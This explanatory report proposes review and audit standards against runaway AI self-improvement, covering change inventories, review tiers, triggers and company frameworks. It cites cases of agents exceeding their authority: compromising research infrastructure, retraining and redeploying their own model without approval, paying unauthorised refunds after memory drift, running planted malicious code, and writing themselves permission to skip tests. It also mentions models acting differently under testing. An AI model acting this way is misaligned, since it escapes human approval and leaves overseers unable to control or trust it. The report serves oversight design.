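# Review and audit standards for guarding against runaway self-improvement in AI systems

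## Runaway self-improvement and what a review can check

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same, so gains can compound. This becomes runaway self-improvement when it proceeds faster than, or outside, what the responsible people understand, approve and can stop. A review standard could help guard against this by specifying which changes to a company's code and training process need a human decision, and what evidence of that decision the company must keep so that someone else can check it later. No adopted standard appears to have been written for exactly this purpose, but AI companies, researchers and other industries have produced many of the parts.

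### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Making one starts with the codebase, a large shared body of software that engineers maintain to gather data, run the training and test the result. The next ingredient is data, which consists of text, images, computer programs, and practice tasks with some way of scoring an answer.

Training begins with pretraining, in which a program runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this stage teaches a model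 to write code, solve science problems and act as a helpful and honest assistant. Evaluation then tests what the trained model can do and how it behaves, and the company decides whether to release it. The finished model runs inside a scaffold, the software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and task loop. A model whose scaffold lets it take many actions in a row is called an agent.

In practice, the sequence is less orderly. Companies test during training and go back for more data. They also often use a new model in their own research before releasing it to the public, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop of people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society.

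AI systems now do some of the work at nearly every stage of AI development. They write code, check it for bugs, filter training data and grade answers. One company employee at the workshop had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new practice environments for training future models, far more than that person could have built alone. AI also helps keep training infrastructure running. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude, the company's model, traced the fault to a single debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours, where a person would have needed two to three days. People still make the large decisions, at least at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people set the research priorities, judge which results to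 pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the company's agents write.

A reviewer needs to know where the AI's influence enters. A successor model (a new model, or a newly trained version of an existing one, that is to replace or assist the current model) gets its behaviour from the code, data and graders used to produce it. A model that wrote some of the code, filtered the data and graded the answers has shaped its successor in several places without changing its own weights. Self-modification therefore means any change an AI system makes to its own weights, scaffold, memory, tools or permissions, or to the process that produces its successor.

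### When self-improvement runs away

Researchers do not agree on what to call runaway self-improvement. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the terms used in nearly thirty publications since 1965 and found that most writers coined a term that nobody used again. In the older definitions, the machine works alone. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that designs better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an early AI that designs an improved version of itself, a process that might continue until it produces superintelligence. In June 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic distinguished a "maximalist" kind, in which a system is smart enough to design its own successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" kind, in which the productivity of AI companies speeds up at a compounding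 rate. An Anthropic essay that Clark co-wrote that month uses the term recursive self-improvement only for the maximalist kind and adds that the company is "not there yet".

AI development today is AI-assisted, meaning that people choose the goals and AI does a growing part of the work toward them. A standard that applied only once AI was fully autonomous would probably start too late. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, raised a related objection in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, and that this could also add to the danger. The broad definition of recursive self-improvement avoids that gap because it doesn't require full automation.

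The researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whom Cunningham quotes, wrote in 2025 of a "runaway feedback loop" in which AI quickly develops more advanced AI and progress becomes extremely fast. They were describing speed, but a review standard needs to compare what the process is doing with what the people in charge understand and control. Even fast progress can stay under control if someone understands each important step, has approved it and could halt it. Control can also be lost slowly, for example if an agent loosens a data filter without approval, nobody notices, and the next three models all learn from material that the company meant to exclude.

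Toner and colleagues describe two ways in which automating AI research makes it harder to oversee. As AI does more of the research, the process yields fewer outputs that people can read, and faster progress leaves less time to notice a problem and intervene. They expect competition to push companies to automate anyway. Workshop participants disagreed about how far automation will go. Some expected rapid progress to a high degree of automation, while others expected a much earlier plateau. New data may not settle the dispute, because the two groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works. One reason to expect a plateau is Amdahl's law, a principle from computing which holds that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole.

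OpenAI showed in the summer of 2026 that a company can stop some of its AI work. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it restricted work on one model, Astra, because of early signs of dangerous hacking ability. In the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in a week, but researchers shifted to other models, which took up about 85% of the difference. Anyone who relies on a company's ability to stop therefore needs to know which work it would halt.

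### How far automation has gone

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This figure covers lines that reached production, and Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The 80% is, if anything, an undercount, because Anthropic's method misses some of Claude's lines and the rest of the code includes some that other software generated automatically.

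The share of code lines that AI writes doesn't show what share of the decisions it makes, though, and is a poor guide to how much it speeds up work. One guess, published on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce a lot of code of very low value. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain.

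A post by Kwa, a researcher at METR, prompted a discussion of what an eightfold rise in output can mean. If a researcher used to spend half the day on code and half on everything else, and each piece of code still needs its usual amount of other work, then making the coding instantaneous would at most double output. An eightfold rise therefore means that one of these assumptions has failed. Perhaps the other work has sped up too, or much of the new code has less thought behind it. Others at METR dispute Kwa's modelling.

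Estimates of the actual speedup are lower than eightfold and less reliable. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was about four times as much output as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In its August risk report, the company said AI-assisted research was significantly faster than research without AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). AP (2026) reported that by November METR judged Anthropic to be developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. However, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

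On 17 September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the concern behind the measurement as a shift from AI that collaborates with people to AI that makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. The percentage doesn't show whether a person checked the work Claude led, or whether that work mattered more or less than the rest.

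Anthropic's evidence on its models' research judgement is mixed. The company selected 129 moments at which a researcher had sent a working session off course, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the models' suggestions with the researchers' choices. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of April 2026 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

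OpenAI measures how long its agents run. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours to the day. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end therefore adds a full day to the total. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the figure as three days of "research output", which OpenAI did not measure. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computation a day at list prices, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. But "researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers, and spending does not measure progress. The rate of human intervention is perhaps more informative. Among successfully completed agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed at least one human intervention over the previous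 six months. People were evidently still guiding the work, but an intervention count does not show whether they understood what they finally accepted.

Another measurement in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is closer to what a review standard needs because it concerns how well people can oversee agents on the company's systems and intervene in their actions. Anthropic planned to have outside evaluators monitor such numbers.

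### From a principle to something a reviewer can check

The principle behind a standard dates from at least 2024, when the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from China and Western countries, declared that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly said in December 2026 that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

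Human assistance is now a weak condition, because a researcher who types in a goal and starts forty agents has assisted. The standard therefore has to rely mostly on approval, and "explicit" approval should mean that a named person looked at a particular change and agreed to it.

Programmers already use code review to check changes to software. The author of a proposed edit to a codebase submits it as a change request, and someone else reads it and accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes before anyone merges it. A standard is a written set of requirements, ideally precise enough for two strangers to agree on whether a company has met them, and compliance means meeting them. An audit is an examination of the evidence for compliance by someone who did not do the work. An auditor looks across many edits, often months later, and checks whether the reviews took place as the standard requires.

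Suppose a company merges 20,000 code changes a quarter, 80% of them written by AI. Only 400 of the 20,000 get the strictest review, because they touch protected components, the parts of the codebase or pipeline that shape what a model becomes or how people monitor it. One of those 400 changes rewrites the filter that keeps certain documents out of the training data. If the company has kept good records, an auditor can find out which agent wrote the change and on whose instructions, which lines it altered, who approved it, whether that person had the authority to do so, and which test results were available at the time. A verifiable record of who or what made a change, from which inputs and with whose approval, is called the change's provenance.

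The auditor cannot establish from any of this that the resulting model is safe. Engineers write the code that trains a model but not its weights, so even someone who reads every line of that code won't learn how the model will behave. Kahn quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describing modern AI as "grown more than designed". A change can be fully documented, be approved by a competent person and pass all its tests, and still contribute to a model that misbehaves in a situation the tests didn't cover. Financial audits have the same limit, because a business with accurate accounts can still be unsound.

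People can also approve changes they don't understand. At Anthropic, where human code review has become a bottleneck, one employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A sign-off from someone in that position would satisfy any rule that requires only a name and a date. A standard that requires informed approval must separately test whether the approver understood the change.

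## Listing the changes a standard must cover

A review standard starts with an inventory of every place where an edit could alter an AI system or its successor, because a company cannot require approval for changes to something it has forgotten about. If the inventory omits the filter on training documents, an agent can loosen that filter and no later check will cover the change.

The list is more reliable if engineers start from the latest finished model and work backwards. Searching the codebase alone misses datasets, agents' saved notes, access rights and settings typed into a web page. For each training job behind the model, engineers write down what went in, which program produced it, and which people and agents could have altered it. For each agent now in use, they list everything it reads when it starts a task and everything it can write to. They then add whatever people use to monitor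 and stop these systems, and give every entry a named owner.

Protected components are those that shape what a model becomes or how people monitor it. Read loosely, that definition covers almost everything, even an agent's text editor, which affects the code the agent writes and so the successor model. A workable rule is to protect a component only if it has a direct effect, rather than one that passes through another change someone will review. This rule covers the document filter, whose output goes straight into training, but not the text editor, because whatever the agent writes with it arrives as a separate change request. At the invented company, 400 changes a quarter touch protected components, or about six each working day. If the definition covered a tenth of the quarter's 20,000 changes, reviewers would face more than thirty a day and would probably start to skim.

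### The routes into a model

| Route | What a harmful or unnoticed change could do |
|---|---|
| Weights | An agent retrains or swaps a model, and every product that runs on it behaves differently at once. |
| Training code | A fault changes what the model learns, and nobody can see it by reading the finished weights. |
| Training data | Material that the company meant to exclude gets in, or examples of good behaviour drop out. |
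| Reward and grading code | The grader gives high marks to the wrong behaviour, and reinforcement learning strengthens it. |
| Evaluations | An easier test, or one whose answers have leaked, makes a dangerous model look safe. |
| Scaffold | A new prompt or task loop lets the same model do things that earlier tests never covered. |
| Memory | An agent saves a bad habit as a lesson and repeats it in later tasks. |
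| Tools | A script with a hidden fault spreads as other agents reuse it. |
| Permissions | An agent gains access to data, weights or release systems without anyone deciding that it should. |
| Compute scheduling | A training run starts, grows or restarts without approval. |
| Monitoring and shutdown code | Alerts stop arriving, logs disappear, or a stop command fails when someone needs it. |

An agent can take several of these routes in one ordinary task. The security company Irregular demonstrated this in September 2026 in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, using a coding agent that ran on the same openly available model as the application it maintained. The application translated plain requests into an invented query language and got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to fix the system, without mentioning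 training. The agent traced the fault to the shared model, retrained it and put the new version into service, which also replaced the model that future copies of the agent would run on.

The researchers also showed that such an update could remove a refusal the model had learned, and that the new weights could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later. Agents proposed retraining more often when training tools and weights were available, and less often when the application itself offered a clear fix. They did not always complete the update. Training and release can each be legitimate engineering work, but nobody had separately authorised agents to do both, so an inventory should record which agents have both permissions.

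A standard should also cover small edits to training data. In a Shanghai AI Laboratory report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained four models further on data that included bad medical answers. The models became more dishonest in general, and much of the effect remained when bad answers made up only 1% of the mix. The experiment covered a late stage of training, so the same percentage may not apply to pretraining. Still, a reviewer can't assume that a filter change is safe because it lets in only a few more documents.

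A standard must cover changes to compute scheduling, because scheduling determines whether a decision to stop has any effect. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, researchers moved much of the computing power to other models. An agent that can edit the scheduler could shift computing power in the same way without asking anyone.

### Why freezing the weights is not enough

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) argues that checking for changes to the weights is not enough to establish whether a system has changed. It proposes asking whether the set of changes an agent can reach is fixed or growing.

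Suppose an agent keeps revising a program whose quality is scored from 0 to 1. If the first draft scores 0.4, the score can rise by at most 0.6. Gains of 0.05 a round could last at most twelve rounds, so over a longer run the gains must shrink toward zero. The same holds for any fixed ceiling. Steady gains can continue only if the ceiling keeps rising, which requires the agent to make changes that it could not make before.

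One hypothesis is that runaway self-improvement can happen while the model's weights stay frozen. For example, an agent may be held up by an unreliable test, one that sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the code. If the agent writes a small script that isolates the problem and keeps it for later rounds, it can check repairs that it couldn't check before, though the model is the same. The model is like a craftsman's hands, and the scaffold is like the workshop. Better tools extend what the hands can do without making them more dexterous, so frozen weights should eventually limit improvement, but they don't guarantee steady behaviour before then.

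An auditor who checks only the weights would catch a system that retrains itself during use but miss one that rewrites its own tools. A model's output can also change its weights, as in SEAL, a system in which the model writes the data for its own further training.

The paper's data are weaker than its logic. On 55 real software faults, two Claude models had up to four rounds each to find a repair. After the first attempt, the stronger model's average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then to 0.029. But the program stopped work on each fault once the model had solved it, so solved faults counted as zero gain in later rounds and the remaining ones were harder. The paper also examines 401 sessions of AI-assisted work at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the amount of code altered fell as the session went on. However, 9,395 sessions by programmers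 working before AI tools showed the same pattern. The paper acknowledges that the slowdown may come from how editing works rather than from a fixed set of reachable changes.

The paper describes an experiment that could settle the question, but the experiment was not run. It would give one fixed model successively richer scaffolds, from no tools to the ability to write and keep new ones. If the model solved no additional tasks with the richer scaffolds, a check on the model alone would miss nothing. The criterion also tends to produce false alarms, since an agent can add tools indefinitely while its gains shrink. It is a good reason to include the scaffold in the inventory, but a poor measure of how dangerous a particular scaffold is.

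Nobody can measure the set of reachable changes directly, but an auditor can compare lists of prompts, tools and permissions from two dates. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open software for testing models, which keeps the scaffold as a written, versioned list. Inspect doesn't record whether an agent extended that list during a test. For long-running agents, a company therefore needs copies of the list from the start and end of the run.

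### How agents drift through memory and tools

The evidence for listing memory and tools is firmer. Liu and colleagues gave eleven models a record of past actions and the feedback each had received, followed by a new request in sales, customer service, medicine or finance. Another AI model judged whether each response was unsafe. In customer service, no model gave an unsafe response in more than 10% of cases without the record, but ten of the eleven did so in at least 90% of cases with it. A typical failure was to offer an unauthorised refund, apparently because similar actions had pleased customers before. The eleventh model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe responses in any of the four fields.

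The researchers constructed all 40 cases, so the percentages show that agents can drift in this way but not how often they do in normal work. The models date from January 2026 or earlier.

Drift can be sudden. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an earlier study of the same problem, followed an agent through many rounds of customer service. The agent's safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60, and the study suggests that particular incidents in an agent's experience can trigger such a collapse. An auditor who tested that agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, so reviewers need to look at what an agent saves as well as how it has behaved so far.

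Liu and colleagues tested tool-building with 25 two-step tasks, in which an agent built a tool for one job and then met a similar but more sensitive one. Depending on the model, the agent reused its tool with an unsafe result in 24% to 56% of cases. Agents did worse with downloaded code, going ahead in 82% to 95% of the 371 cases where the researchers had planted malicious code in a public repository.

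Written reminders to be careful worked much better for some models and tasks than others. They cut Gemini 3 Pro's rate on the malicious repositories from 95% to under 3%, but cut the rate for Doubao, a ByteDance model, only from 88% to 83%. A similar reminder about memory eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales but left the rate of unsafe responses in customer service at 100%. A company that has added such a reminder still needs to control which memories and tools its agents keep.

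### A rule for sorting changes into tiers

Reviewers can't give every entry in the inventory equal attention. Three tiers are probably enough, and a change's reach into the successor, its effect on oversight and its reversibility determine where it belongs:

- **Strict:** the change could directly shape a successor, or could weaken people's ability to watch, test or stop an AI system. Every change to a protected component belongs here.
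- **Elevated:** the change does neither, but restoring the earlier version would not undo its effects.
- **Ordinary:** everything else.

A standard has to judge reversibility by whether a change's effects can be undone, not by whether the file can be restored. Deleting a bad memory takes seconds, but it doesn't recover the refunds an agent has already paid out because of it. A change that belongs in a strict tier should stay there even if it is easy to reverse. Restoring the old training code doesn't alter a model already trained with the new code, and turning a monitor back on doesn't show what happened while it was off.

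Software should assign the review tier based on which component a change touches, because an author in a hurry has a reason to choose the lightest tier. A person may raise the tier freely, but lowering it should require strict review. Related edits should count as a single change, or an agent could split a change that needs strict review into several harmless-looking pieces. Anything an agent can write to starts in the elevated tier until someone classifies it. The inventory is also a protected component, because removing a file from the list ends the file's protection without altering the file.

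Published schemes mostly grade something other than individual changes. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), whose title means "When AI starts building itself", is a July commentary from the Economic Observer, a Chinese newspaper. It is not an official standard. It proposes five levels:

1. Ordinary research assistance needs no extra limits.
2. Automatic optimisation toward a fixed goal has to run in isolation and keep logs.
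3. A system that forms its own hypotheses and modifies its own structure gets restricted resources and permissions, and must undergo outside testing.
4. A system that does most of the research and development needs a special licence and continuous audit.
5. Full recursive self-improvement may not proceed unsupervised, and every experiment requires the highest safeguards and joint international assessment.

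These levels describe how much of the work an AI system does, which helps in deciding how closely to watch a project but can lead reviewers to misjudge a single edit. A level 1 assistant that changes one line of shutdown code would face no extra limits, while a level 4 system correcting a spelling mistake would be under continuous audit. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes a different five-level scale, by thirty-five Chinese researchers, that also grades the AI.

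Sorting changes one at a time would miss their combined effect, which the commentary does address. The commentary defines full self-improvement as a loop in which a system finds its own weaknesses, proposes a remedy, carries it out, evaluates the result independently, and repeats the process with less and less human help. One of its four "gates" would divide those steps so that no single system performs them all. A company could approve a dozen sensible changes that together hand the whole loop to one agent. The inventory should therefore also record which of these steps each agent carries out.

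In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which system configurations call for stronger safeguards. In its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the institute expects gains to compound across models, tools and the software that coordinates agents, which is another reason to list changes beyond those to the weights. It also acknowledges that there is no consensus on which signals should prompt closer monitoring or a pause.

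### Ten changes at the invented company

Most of the invented company's changes are ordinary, but the ten below include a much higher proportion of strict ones because those are harder to recognise.

| Change | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent corrects a help page for the expenses system | Ordinary | Restoring the old page undoes it |
| An agent speeds up search on the public website | Ordinary | Restoring the old code undoes it |
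| An agent moves customer records and deletes the old copy | Elevated | Nobody can get the old copy back |
| An agent saves a debugging script for other agents to use | Elevated | Agents may act on it before anyone removes it |
| An agent rewrites the filter on training documents | Strict | The output goes directly into a successor |
| An agent drops twelve unreliable questions from a safety test | Strict | The shorter test may miss a dangerous ability |
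| An engineer makes training jobs restart whenever they stop | Strict | A job could restart after someone has halted it on purpose |
| An agent cuts storage of agent transcripts from a year to a week | Strict | Auditors lose the evidence they need |
| An agent adds a line to its own saved instructions | Strict, in this case | The line tells it to skip a test |
| An agent speeds up training code and slightly alters the results | Strict | The difference ends up in the successor's weights |

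The agent that edits its own instructions is a hard case because most such edits are harmless. A note that a server is slow in the mornings can save time. In this example, however, the agent has written that it may skip a slow test when a change is small. The edit is one line long and anyone could delete it, but it weakens the testing of the agent's later work.

It is hard to predict whether such edits will make an agent better or worse. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some of them rewrote their own core instruction files. The researchers gave one of the rewritten files to four models and tested whether they resisted commands hidden in web pages. All four resisted slightly better than before, though two improved by only one case out of thirty. The researchers attributed this to the unusual amount of discussion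 about security on the network, and an agent that read something else might have changed for the worse.

The company can make most of these decisions in advance by splitting the file. One part is a protected component that the agent can't write to. It holds the agent's limits, its testing and logging duties, and the rules for when it must ask a person. The other part holds working notes, which are elevated. The notes become strict if the company trains new models on the agent's transcripts (the logs of its instructions, output and actions), because the notes then help shape a successor. *Recursive Self-Improvement* (Schmid) describes an existing method that edits a scaffold partly to produce better records for training future models.

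However, splitting one file isn't enough. The agents in the Moltbook experiment stored what they learned in six different forms, including logs and program code. The rule has to cover anything the agent reads back later, whatever the file is called.

The faster training code is hard for a different reason. Speed-ups of this kind are valuable and common. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, made one piece of the code used to train Gemini 23% faster, according to Schmid. Programmers usually expect a speed-up to leave the output unchanged, but with training code this is often impossible because computers round numbers as they go. If a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two 0.4s together first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A faster program may add the same numbers in a different order,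 and over billions of steps the weights come out slightly different.

The reviewer has to tell harmless rounding from a real change in what the model learns. One way is to train several small models with the old code and several with the new, varying only the random starting point within each group. If the two groups differ no more than the models within each group do, rounding is a plausible explanation. The comparison should cover behaviour as well as average error, because a program can save time by skipping the longest documents without reporting it, which might barely change the average error. The company trains three new models a year, so a mistake merged just before a training run could stay in the resulting model for about four months, until the next one replaces it.

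## Deciding when stricter review begins

Sorting changes into tiers works the same way whether AI agents write a tenth of a company's code or nearly all of it. So the company also needs a way to notice when its whole development process has become riskier, so that it can move more changes into the strict tier, call in outside reviewers or hold back a training run. A trigger is a measured level of capability, automation or speed at which this stricter review begins. The company should choose it well in advance, because people who are about to reach a trigger have an incentive to decide that it was set too low.

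To decide when stricter review begins, a company can measure what its models are able to do, how much of its research they do in practice, or how fast successive models improve. The rate of improvement is the most direct sign of runaway self-improvement, but it usually changes last, after models have become more capable and staff have handed more work over to them.

### How each kind of trigger fails

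Capability tests are cheap to run, and companies already use them. But *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the tests relevant to AI research cover software engineering. They reveal little about whether a model can pick a promising research idea. Test questions can also leak into training data, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. If a model already solves 98% of the tasks in a test, a far more capable successor can score at most two percentage points higher. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

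OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sensibly treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out.

Measures of automation are closer to daily practice, but it is hard to turn them into a statement about research as a whole. A formula that METR (2026) published in July shows why. Let β be the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, g the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, and σ a measure of how easily extra code can stand in for other work. If researchers divide their time in the best possible way, the overall speedup U is:

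U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI makes coding eight times as fast. If code is a poor substitute for other work (σ = 0.5), research as a whole goes 2.2 times as fast. If it is a good substitute (σ = 2), research goes 4.5 times as fast. A company with the same measured coding speedup could therefore be just above a twofold trigger for research speed or far above it.

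Surveying staff does not solve the problem. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR concluded that the company's survey on model use provided little evidence about overall risk. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and its own earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

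Measures of how fast AI is improving don't identify the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new training method can evidently speed up progress without AI doing more of the research. The cause hardly matters for triggering stricter review, because faster progress gives reviewers less time to catch a mistake in either case. A company therefore shouldn't be able to delay stricter review by disputing the cause.

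### What the companies have committed to

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls its highest threshold for self-improvement Critical. The online essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes the wording. A model is Critical if it amounts to "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if for several months it causes generational improvements, such as the step from OpenAI o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard. A lower threshold, High, requires stronger security when a model helps each researcher about as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would.

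OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework separately, to meet legal requirements. Its top tier for loss of control describes a model that outperforms the most expert people on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and can escape monitoring. If a model's remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI will not deploy it without further safeguards. OpenAI makes that decision by "holistic judgment", informed by test results.

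Anthropic sets a lower threshold in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation by AI is a plausible cause. In November the company wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an earlier revision, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, and committed to regular risk reports.

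Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the acceleration threshold when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation threshold when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. At either threshold, the framework calls for tighter security and for a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, before large internal deployments as well as public release.

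Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, starts from catastrophic outcomes, including loss of control, and works backwards. If a model would contribute substantially to one of them, Meta may develop or deploy it only after defining, installing and validating safeguards. Two executives, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, assign the risk level. Meta also promises to give the authorities summaries of the risk from internal use, where appropriate, and faster updates after any "unprecedentedly rapid increase" in relevant capabilities, though it sets no numerical threshold for such an increase.

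All four companies make the final judgement themselves.

### OpenAI's speed criterion in numbers

Suppose a generational gain took 20 weeks in 2024 and now takes 4. Progress is five times as fast, but the threshold is met only after this pace has lasted several months. If "several" means three, or 13 weeks, the company makes 65 weeks' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the threshold is met. If it means six, the company makes 130 weeks' worth, or two and a half years. At twice the 2024 pace, six months would produce one year's worth.

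The hypothetical company trains three models a year, or about one every 17 weeks. At five times that rate, it would train fifteen a year, and an auditor who reported quarterly would have to cover almost four new models in each report.

The essay argues that nobody could say when OpenAI had crossed this line. OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement, explained how to equate one release with another, or said how long "several months" is. The uncertainty range for growth in pretraining efficiency, one of the best-measured trends, spans a factor of about three, so a fivefold acceleration might be hard to distinguish from noise. The essay also objects that OpenAI certifies itself. For GPT-5.5, the company named outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. Under certain conditions, OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable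 system without comparable protection.

Some of this is easy to fix. OpenAI has named the gap from o1 to o3 as its reference, so it could choose a set of difficult tasks, record how both models score, and count an equal gain on a common scale as a generation. It would have to add harder tasks as models approached the maximum score. For "several months", OpenAI would only have to specify a number. For a review standard, though, it would be better to start stricter review after the first unusually fast generation and lift it if the next one is slower.

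Crude measurement also matters less when the threshold is far from the current estimate. METR's best estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That range fairly comfortably rules out a fivefold acceleration, but it is too wide to determine whether the company has passed a twofold one.

None of these repairs makes the Critical threshold earlier. The essay proposes to halt when an independent body judges that a model's time horizon has reached two months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Two months is roughly what a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference, though the essay's author concedes the number is somewhat arbitrary. The proposal is at least a definite commitment, but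 it depends on the kind of testing that Kinniment and colleagues find increasingly difficult. In the discussion below the essay, one reader argued for stopping at once because each new model makes a pause harder. The author agreed that this would be ideal but thought a future threshold was politically easier to accept.

### Measuring how much oversight is missing

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics and define oversight as understanding a research process and exercising informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight the process needs and the oversight people achieve. If the invented company's changes to protected components double from 400 to 800 a quarter while the same people spend the same hours reviewing them, the gap widens because the process needs more oversight than before and isn't getting it.

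AI can also narrow the gap by freeing researchers to do reviews and by producing logs that may be easier to inspect than a person's work. But a company may instead spend the time it saves on building the next model faster.

Two of the metrics test directly whether oversight works, which is a job for an audit. The other twelve are possible inputs for triggers:

| What the company would measure | Ease of collection | How the number can mislead |
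|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | High | Answers leak, or the company omits weak results |
| People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate | The choice of tasks and people decides the winner |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Models behave better when they recognise a test |
| Computing power needed for a fixed score | Moderate to high | Larger training runs can look like better methods |
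| Staff views on productivity | High | Novelty and the wording of questions shift the answers |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | Staff have a reason to play it down |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | An open window is not the same as attention |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | An AI that hides well lowers the count |
| Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Hiring also follows budgets and strategy |
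| Use of computing power by activity | Fairly high | Staff can label the same job in different ways |
| Computing's share of research spending | Fairly high | A change in chip prices moves it |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Fairly high | Permission is not the same as use |

The measures that are easiest to collect are often the easiest to manipulate. A company can train a model to do well on a familiar test or reword a survey without leaving an obvious trace. Permission lists are probably the most useful measure for the effort, because an auditor can compare them with the settings of the access system. Tracking AI's part in large decisions is more revealing, but someone must first define which decisions count as large. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting that information when people sign off a training run. They also suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures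 to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

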